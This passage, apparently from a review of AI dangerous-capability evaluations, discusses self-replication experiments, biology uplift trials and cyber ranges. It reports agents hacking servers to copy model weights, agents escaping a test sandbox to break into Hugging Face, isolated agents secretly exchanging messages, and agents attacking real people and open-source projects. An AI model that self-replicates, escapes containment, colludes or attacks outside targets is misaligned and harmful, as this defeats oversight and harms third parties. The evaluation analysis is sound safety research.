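Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took over the target more often than Qwen3.6-27B but completed the whole task less often. Once it had taken over the target, it produced a working copy in only about one in six runs, compared with more than half for Qwen3.6-27B. Testing only the hacking would therefore have reversed the models' ranking. The numbers of runs were small (31 and 48), so the exact difference is uncertain.

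For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest loss came at the handover between two agents. The first agent broke into the target and then started a second to do the copying, but the second agent found the model's files in only about 40% of the runs that had gained full control. An evaluator who tested hacking and copying separately could easily miss this failure, because they would normally give the second agent a clean starting point.

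Closed models improved quickly at the same task. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. GPT-5 failed in all 47 of its runs, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in a third of 36 runs. These models could not reach their own weights, which their developers keep on company servers, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. They showed they could hack a computer and deploy a language model on it, but they did not replicate themselves.

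The two environments removed different obstacles.

| Obstacle | Pan and colleagues (2025) | Air and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access to a computer | Login details supplied | The agent had to break in, but the target had an easy flaw and no layers of defence |
| Paying for computing power | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Obtaining the weights | Already on the agent's machine | Already on the agent's machine; for closed models, the weights belonged to another model |
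| Starting the copy | Start-up scripts supplied, some software missing | The agent had to set up the software |
| Staying in operation | One greeting | One response; in some runs, the copy went on to attack another target |

*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026), a Euronews report on the Palisade experiment, quotes scientists calling autonomous AI self-replication "no longer hypothetical". That is a reasonable description of open-weight models attacking weak, undefended servers. According to The Decoder, Palisade also published a simulator of what would happen if agents spread as effectively in the real world, but this assumes that real targets are as easy to hack as the test ones. The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate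 known hacking techniques. A criminal could supply whatever the agent lacks, such as money or a rented computer, so the agent would not need to complete every step alone.

### What success at the steps implies about the whole

The invented ten-step task had a 35% chance of success if its steps, at 90% each, were independent. If they are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. Suppose the agent misunderstands its tools in one run out of ten and would fail every step of that run, but completes the other nine. Its chance of success is then 90%. If each step instead fails in a different tenth of the runs, no run succeeds. The chance could be closer to 0% if early steps use up a resource that later ones need. Air and colleagues divided the work between two agents for this reason, since hacking the target could fill a single open-weight model's context window.

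Recovery from error also changes the success rate for the whole task. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the whole task succeeds 60% of the time. If earlier mistakes make later steps harder, as in the dictionary exercise, the rate for the whole task falls.

An agent may also skip a step. In Palisade's second stage, where a copy attacked another machine, 79% of runs reached the login milestone but 94% gained full control, because the flaw in that machine let the copy bypass the login. An evaluator who multiplied the milestone rates would have concluded that at most 79% of runs could gain full control.

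Retries can have the largest effect, depending on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out the consequences mathematically. For *k* milestones, a small chance *p* of passing each one, and a large number of attempts *B*, the probability of eventually completing the task is approximately

- *Bp*<sup>*k*</sup> if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and
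- (*Bp*)<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*! if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

Here an attempt means one try at one milestone, and the approximations hold only while completion remains unlikely. Suppose two agents each have a 10% chance of passing each of four milestones, so that component tests would give identical results for both, and each agent gets 100 attempts in total. The agent that starts again after every failure needs four successes in a row and has about a 0.9% chance of getting them. The agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes altogether and has about a 99% chance.

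Whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure also affects how much a record of complete failure should reassure an evaluator. Suppose an agent fails all ten tests at each of four milestones. Under the assumptions of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, the evaluator can be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of completing the task in use is no more than 1%, but only up to a certain number of attempts. That number is at least 169 if every failure erases all progress, and 10 if the agent keeps its progress. To have the same assurance for twice as many attempts, the evaluator needs about 19% more tests if failures erase progress, and roughly twice as many if they don't.

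Self-replication probably falls between the two cases. An account the agent has opened or a file it has copied usually survives a later mistake. But if a mistake alerts the owner of a computer, the agent could lose everything it has gained there. Monitoring therefore affects how much retries help as well as how hard each step is. Neither Fudan nor Palisade tested agents against active defenders.

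Copies multiply only if each one produces, on average, more than one working copy before somebody shuts it down. At the 19% success rate of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, each copy would need about six attempts. When Palisade restarted the experiment from saved versions of successful copies, the rate was 9% at the second stage and 6% at the third. At 6%, each copy would need about 17 attempts. If attempts take few resources and go unnoticed, such low rates offer little protection.

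Restarting from saved successes is a form of milestone testing. If a chain had only one attempt at each stage, and the stages were independent, about one chain in 1,000 would reach a third new machine at these rates. Air and colleagues also report an unbroken chain, in which Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. This is direct evidence that an agent can complete the whole sequence against easy targets, but one successful chain is not enough to estimate how often it would do so.

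Evaluators who test complete runs do not have to assume anything about how steps combine, and they can record milestones during the same runs to see where agents fail, as Air and colleagues did. If complete success is too rare to observe, evaluators have to infer it from the parts. The limits that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate then hold only under two conditions that component tests cannot confirm: the agent cannot bypass a milestone, and its chance of passing each one is never higher in use than it was in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the run.

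## Biology and chemistry: from test questions to laboratory work

An agent can copy itself onto another computer entirely in software, whereas a biological or chemical task usually ends with laboratory work. A language model can explain a method or suggest why an experiment failed, but someone else has to handle the cells and chemicals. An evaluator who reports that a model can "carry out" such a task may therefore mean that the model wrote a usable answer, that it produced a complete plan, or that a person finished the procedure with its help. Evaluators know a lot about the answers models write, but much less about whether people can finish procedures with a model's help.

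Researchers study finished procedures by measuring *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, sorts biological evaluations by method and by domain. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks. In red-team exercises, experts probe a model interactively for harmful abilities and for weaknesses in its safeguards. Controlled studies compare people who use a model with people who use something else, such as a search engine. The Forum lists 18 published evaluations from 2023 and 2024, six of which include a controlled study.

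| Domain | What the evaluator tests |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | General biological facts and concepts |
| Scientific reasoning | Research tasks, such as reviewing literature or interpreting a figure |
| Hazardous biological knowledge | Detailed knowledge needed for one stage of creating a biological threat, including how to troubleshoot it |
| Automated processes | Whether the system can carry out a stage by itself, on a computer or physically |

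The Forum separates the last domain from the others because it concerns carrying out the steps independently, not only knowing how. This distinction is close to the one between latent and executed capability, but the most common case doesn't fit it well. If a novice completes an experiment with a chatbot's advice, the model has supplied only knowledge, and the person has carried out the steps. The result depends on both, and only a controlled study can show whether the person would have succeeded alone.

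Tests of hazardous knowledge are also component tests. The Forum divides the creation of a threat into six stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent and then amplifying the harm, and a test may cover only one of them.

### What question tests measure

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, contains questions on how to fix failed laboratory experiments and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. eWeek reported that experts with internet access averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties. By 2026 the latest models scored 55–61%, about as well as teams of leading virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Scores are not always comparable, because many of the questions include images and some developers leave those questions out. The *Beam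 Model Technical Report* gives a score without them and warns against treating it as a result for the whole test.

Refusals can distort such scores too. When SecureBio ran two related tests on a pre-release model, only Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher, and only after a correction for refusals. Both had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions and may have answered the easier ones, which could inflate their corrected scores.

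A high score shows that a model can diagnose a problem that an expert has already noticed and described in technical language. A novice at the bench has to notice the problem first, describe it well enough to get a good answer, and recognise a bad answer.

Some studies have therefore given the questions to novices who could consult a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight sets of tasks done entirely on a computer. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with language models in this study were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the assisted novices scored 28%, better than the average expert but about half of what the latest models score alone. The novices may not have used those same models, so their inability to use models well might explain only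 part of the difference.

Earlier studies found much less uplift. The same review describes an OpenAI study of 100 people, in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight advantage over the internet, and an exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which language models made no significant difference to the quality of attack plans. The models have improved since then, but writing a plan is also a different task from answering a question, so the rise from almost no uplift to a fourfold one cannot be attributed to better models alone.

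### FUSE: knowing, bypassing and acting

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tried to measure more of the route from a question to a harmful result. They define a model's dangerous capability as its ability to move an attacker along a "misuse path" of three stages, called know, bypass and act. The attacker they assume has general scientific knowledge but no special expertise or laboratory, and uses the model through its ordinary commercial service. They tested twelve commercial models, released between March 2023 and August 2026, in both biology and chemistry.

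**Know.** Each model answered 3,773 multiple-choice questions with four options. The researchers estimated a model's knowledge θ from the formula

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>)

where b is the difficulty of the question and 0.25 is the chance of guessing correctly. A model whose knowledge equals the difficulty of a question has a 62.5% chance of getting it right. Most of the questions concern ordinary science, and only 304 are specific to a hazard. Ranking the models on those 304 alone gave nearly the same order.

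In the bypass test, an AI agent played the attacker in 298 five-round conversations, adapting its approach to the model's replies. An automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the model's defence from 0 to 100, with higher scores for stronger resistance.

**Act.** Each model received 200 open-ended technical questions. If it answered, the judge scored the answer from 0 to 100 for how complete it was, how practicable, how easily someone could get the resources, and how far it went beyond published material. Jin and colleagues call this score the severity, and they combine it with how often the model answers:

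expected harm = (1 − share of questions not answered) × average severity of the answers

The table shows six of the twelve models.

| Model | Correct answers, biology / chemistry | Defence | Questions not answered | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67% / 44% | 65.3 | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88% / 80% | 96.3 | 12% | 72.8 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% / 72% | 60.2 | 1% | 74.3 | 73.6 |
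| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85% / 74% | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78% / 76% | 89.9 | 14% | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% / 79% | 99.6 | 18% | 78.0 | 63.9 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every request, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered fewer but gave more useful answers, so the two models have almost the same expected harm. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted harmful requests about as well as any model, but its answers were the most severe when it did comply.

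Jin and colleagues conclude that the stages measure different things. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation was 0.56 between knowledge and defence, 0.47 between knowledge and severity, and 0.33 between defence and severity. These figures are very uncertain because there are so few models. The interval for defence and severity runs from −0.28 to 0.78, and none of the correlations is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Pairs of models are better evidence. For example, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical overall knowledge, but their defence scores differed by nearly 30 points.

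Claude Opus 4 scored 97 for defence in biology but 82 in chemistry, although its estimated knowledge was stronger in chemistry. A developer who tests only for biological misuse could easily miss a weakness like this in chemistry.

The defence scores reflect the service as a whole more than the model alone. Three Claude Opus models returned an empty reply in 68–79% of turns, apparently because a filter had removed the text, and the researchers counted each empty reply as a successful refusal. If they had scored every conversation with no visible reply as zero, these models would have scored between 24 and 29. That is an extreme assumption, but the size of the drop indicates how much the scores depend on the filter.

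Three experts checked the automated judge on 50 conversations and 50 answers. They agreed closely with one another, and the judge ranked the items in roughly the same order as they did (rank correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for severity). But its scores were 23.8 points higher than theirs for defence and 18.4 points higher for severity, so it rated the models as both safer in conversation and more dangerous in their answers than the experts did. Adjusting the severity scores to the experts' scale lowers the models' averages from 69–78 to 52–56. Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models.

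A high score in the "act" stage shows at most that a model has written an answer that looks usable. It does not show that the model can complete a harmful task, because the framework excludes physical work and long projects by autonomous agents, and nobody tries to follow the instructions the models write. The answers also come from a separate set of questions, not from the conversations in the "bypass" stage. This was a sensible way to get enough answers to score from well-defended models, but it means that no single test followed a request through all the stages. The models answered 77–100% of these questions, many of which have legitimate uses, so the expected harm is not an estimate of how often an attacker with an openly dangerous request would succeed.

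### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice from a model helps novices do physical laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

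The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that represent parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve and left them to work out how. People in the model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

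Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, fewer than almost everyone had expected.

| Completion of the core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) | 12.0% | 27.0% |
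| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The model group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). Participants did real laboratory work, but they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or use the product of one task in the next. The trial was therefore still a set of component tests, and its completion rate is the share of people who passed all three.

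### What nine successes can show

With only nine successes in total, the trial provides little evidence about moderate effects. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models having reduced a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters or having more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues calculated how often their trial would have detected a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have found a significant difference only 36% of the time. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would still have missed the effect about one time in four, even though an improvement of that size might matter a great deal to an attacker.

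The result is strong evidence against the larger effects that people had predicted. If the forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 people in the model group would have finished, but only four did. The trial also established how rarely unaided novices succeed, which had been disputed.

After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This estimate uses more information than the comparison of four successes with five, but it applies to individual tasks, and the analysis was not their planned main test.

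They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, more people in the model group than in the comparison group got that far. These are not 21 separate pieces of evidence, because someone who gets further at the first step is likely to be ahead at the next few. Still, the result suggests that the models helped people get started, which a count of finished tasks would not show.

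### Bad advice and unpractised hands

The gap between the models' test scores and the novices' results could mean that laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, which people acquire mainly through practice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This fits the explanation, because a video can show techniques that are hard to describe in text.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another cause in the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with choosing which pieces of DNA to join and by what general method, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly because the right pieces were among those they asked for. Many of them had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong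 ones.

| Stage of the task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The success rate at the bench was 41% among the 29 people who were in a position to succeed, compared with 21% among all 56 who requested materials. The higher figure may overstate the novices' manual skill, since people who chose correctly were probably more careful in general. Still, about half of those who requested materials had failed before their skill at the bench could matter, and the models had often given them wrong advice. Hong and colleagues saw the same problem in the transcripts, where models frequently produced incorrect sequences.

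This complicates the idea of an execution gap. Some of what looked like a failure to turn knowledge into action was a failure of the models' knowledge, even though they had beaten experts on troubleshooting questions. The novices' skill with the models also mattered, though the trial does not show how much. Four in ten novices never uploaded an image, but neither uploading more images nor using the models more heavily predicted success at growing cells.

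Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They note that many students and amateurs learn laboratory work every year. In their view, inexperience offers little security because the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

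The trial supports part of this. More than half of the participants without a model learned to grow cells in eight weeks, far more than the researchers had expected. But the trial's participants lacked the teachers and working protocols that most students have, and hardly any completed the full set of tasks. Basic skills may therefore be easy to learn one at a time but hard to combine.

### Experiments with trained staff and robots

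Models have contributed more when people or machines already able to do the experiments handle the physical work. The Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents at Stanford, designed 92 small antibody-like proteins to bind to variants of the COVID-19 virus. Scientists at the research organisation Biohub made and tested them, and two bound well to both the newer variants and the original virus. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026), one of those scientists says that the agents had no information about the laboratory's equipment, so its staff had to decide which suggestions were worth pursuing.

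Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* describes a similar division of labour in work on viruses that infect bacteria and can't infect people. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute trained specialised AI models on DNA, then built and tested 285 of the genomes the models proposed. Sixteen produced working viruses, a success rate of about 6%. That rate is good enough for a laboratory that can test hundreds of designs, although it would be a poor exam score.

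Robots can remove some of the manual work. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it designed more than 36,000 experiments on making a harmless fluorescent protein. After six rounds, the cost had fallen to $422 per gram, below the previous record of $698. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that people chose the problem and set the limits, GPT-5 worked out the details of the experiments, and the automated laboratory ran them.

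This experiment is closer to executed capability than anything in FUSE, because the model's designs led to physical results and it used those results to plan the next round. It is less clear how much of the improvement was due to GPT-5. The largest jump came when the team gave it internet access and data analysis tools, but people also improved two of the biological ingredients in that round. The experiment also depended on an expensive facility whose owners wanted it to succeed, and an attacker would need either their own laboratory or a company willing to run the work.

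Agents are also getting better at the stages before laboratory work. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents could begin to operate specialised biological software, which could make it usable by people with less expertise. They recommend further tests of whether agents can design anything with it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory-automation tasks. These are executed capabilities on a computer and belong to the Forum's fourth domain, although someone must still make the molecule in a laboratory.

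### Whether the tests overstate the danger or the trials come too late

There is a strong case that question tests overstate the danger for novices using mid-2025 models. Participants could use models including OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists, but the group still did no better at the core tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. METR (2026), written by a co-author of the trial, adds that some people lowered their estimates somewhat.

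*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) had argued that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial weakens this claim for novices with eight weeks and no other help, but does not test it for trained biologists, who can write precise questions and discard wrong answers. In the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio's specialists judged that this 2026 model gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks, although it still needed human input. Their judgment is informed opinion rather than a controlled comparison, but it concerns the people who would probably be able to make dangerous use of a model first.

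The opposite complaint, that trials come too late, is also correct. Four new leading models appeared while the trial was running, and its results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly written questions. This removes one known cause of failure, but better advice may only bring more novices to a step they cannot perform. Only another trial could measure how many more would now succeed, and none of the later laboratory work described above compared novices with and without a 2026 model.

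Both complaints can be true. Question tests overestimated how much 2025 models would help a novice, and the trial cannot show the most that 2026 models would help. An evaluator with only a recent test score and an old trial has to guess how the relationship between test scores and trial results has changed.

A METR proposal calls for running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests are still predictive, and using question tests for releases in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range of what major biology benchmarks cost, and adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. Finding skilled staff is harder than finding the money. Trials of expert teams would be even harder to run, because there are fewer experts to recruit and no agreed measure of success for new research. The proposal also depends on the developer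 being able to tighten a model's safeguards if the results are worrying, so open-weight models would have to be tested before release.

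## Cyberattack: from set challenges to networks and real systems

A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, so evaluators can watch a model attempt all of it without a laboratory or a human assistant. Their findings depend on the target they choose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a progression from "chat-based probing" to isolated challenges and then to simulated attacks on whole networks. Other evaluators test whether models can exploit flaws in real software. In July 2026, agents under test also broke into a real company's systems.

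| Kind of test | What the model does | What it shows that the previous kind did not |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Answers in text | |
| Isolated challenges | Breaks into one prepared system | The model can turn its knowledge into an attack that works |
| Working exploits | Writes code that takes advantage of a flaw in real software | The skill extends beyond puzzles built for testing |
| Network ranges | Chains many steps across many computers | The model can keep a long attack going and choose what to do next |
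| Live systems | Attacks computers that people use and defend | The attack works on a target that nobody designed to be beatable |

### From answers to working exploits

A model can describe a software flaw correctly and still write an attack that doesn't run. Isolated challenges, such as the capture-the-flag exercises that OpenAI used on gpt-oss, test whether the attack works, because the model passes only if it retrieves the hidden text. AISI sorts its challenges into four levels. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suit an expert with at least ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

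Each of these challenges was designed to have a solution. Tests of exploit development are less clear-cut, and a model can partly succeed. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the leading models at developing exploits. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on the ExploitBench test, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models achieved full control of the target, the test's highest level of success, on 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 never did, so it would have helped an attacker who needed full control much less than one might expect from its score.

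These figures soon became out of date. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on the public version of ExploitBench in September. However, noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. If that figure is right, the perfect score may be misleading because Astra learned about the older flaws from its training data, or the new tasks may simply be harder.

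A low score on an exploit test can also understate a model's ability, because some flaws in programs can't be exploited. OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in the company's evaluations. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. If all 198 are impossible, the highest possible score is 78%, and a model that scored 70% would have solved about nine tenths of the solvable tasks.

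### The 32-step range

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported the first complete attack on the range in April 2026. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a later saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview.

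| Model | Complete attacks | Exact 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the last three rows with any confidence. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, a difference of at least three completions would still appear about 37% of the time. A single run also changes the score noticeably. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's earlier result for GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10.

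Results from AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", are better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved. The range simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first never did. The first checkpoint had got stuck in the part of the range that contains ordinary computers, so AISI did not conclude from its failure that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

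The number of steps completed is more informative than the number of complete attacks. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and the first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22. Three of the ten Mythos runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, which is just over half of the attack and only slightly more than Opus 4.6. The average of 22 therefore does not describe a typical Mythos run.

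If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the run, a 30% chance of completing all 32 steps would require a success rate of about 96.3% at each step, and a 60% chance about 98.4%. A small improvement in per-step reliability can therefore double the completion rate. Under the same assumptions, failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. The failed Mythos runs got further than that, which suggests that the harder steps come later, although seven runs are too few to be sure.

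A model with a 30% completion rate has an 83% chance of completing the attack at least once in five independent runs. AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that did not get as far. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the token limit, so AISI expects a larger budget to improve it further.

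The later models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole simulation, according to The Decoder's report on AISI's July results. Kimi K3 got about halfway, according to another report by The Decoder.

The results for open-weight models also show that two models can do equally well on isolated challenges without getting equally far through a range. On AISI's isolated challenges, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the range, it matched only the older Opus 4.5. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. The record of steps also doesn't show whether a stalled model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

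### What the range leaves out

In these ranges, the model starts with access to the network, which contains vulnerabilities that form a complete attack path. The network has no active defenders and little of the software companies use to detect intruders, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has gained access to them.

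The missing defenders could make a large difference. If a defender had a hypothetical 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each step, the attacker would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only about 19% of the time, and a completion rate of 30% would fall to about 6%. A capable model might act more carefully if alarms mattered, but AISI's results cannot show whether it would, because its ranges do not penalize a model for setting off alarms.

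Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, has measured evasion separately. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests, including 22 short challenges and ten long scenarios in which the model must plan an attack, adapt and recover from failures.

| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short challenges: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
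| Short challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short challenges: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was good at two of the three kinds of short challenge but failed nearly three quarters of its attempts at the long scenarios. Astra greatly narrowed this execution gap, but performance on evasion hardly changed. If these results are representative, Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol would be smaller on a closely monitored network than on an undefended one. However, the results come from a small number of challenges, and the long scenarios were not simply chains of the short ones.

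Other researchers have tried to fill the gaps in existing ranges. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) puts an AI defender into the network. The attacking agent knows the entry point's address but has no network map or passwords. AISI also plans to add monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

Experts have to design each range by hand, so there are few of them, and a model's score may depend heavily on a few scenarios. *RangeFactory* (2026) uses AI agents to combine isolated challenges into networks automatically and to check that someone could attack each network from start to finish. It produced 1,148 ranges from 287 chains of attack, varying the length of the chain, the size of the network and how much the attacker knew at the start. Leading agents were much better at gaining a first foothold than at continuing through several sections of a network. This gap appears across hundreds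 of chains, so it is unlikely to come from one unusually difficult step, as it could with a single range.

### Attacks on real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. To measure what the models could do, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in this service. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet and flaws the agents found in the company's own systems.

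Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 workers in the live service that handles Hugging Face's datasets. They also gained full control of at least one production machine, obtained internal credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) calls the intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts.

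METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concludes that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

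The intrusion is therefore evidence about a large group of agents, and it is hard to say what any one of them could have done alone. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, carried out most of the intrusion. One GPT-5.6 agent reproduced an attack that other agents had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but the system denied its attempts to gain broader access. Crediting GPT-5.6 Sol with the whole intrusion would overstate what that model had shown.

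METR's account has limits too. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

A second incident followed within weeks, and the agents achieved much less. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs on two cyber ranges, for which AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting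 harm, but it judged that several cases came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on people being alert.

Anthropic had also recently reported incidents. AISI groups these with OpenAI's incidents and its own as signs that capable agents can cause harm from inside a developer's or tester's systems without anyone intending to misuse the agents. How often agents attack targets that nobody told them to attack is a question about propensity. The incidents are also evidence of ability because they show what agents achieved on systems that no evaluator had prepared.

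### Whether range results carry over

On one reading, the Hugging Face intrusion confirms the evidence from the ranges. Models completed a simulated takeover of a company network in April and May, and agents carried out a long, multi-stage attack on a real company in July. OpenAI concludes that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". In some ways the real attack was harder than the range, because the agents had to find their own way in, they discovered flaws that nobody had planted, and no path to the end was guaranteed.

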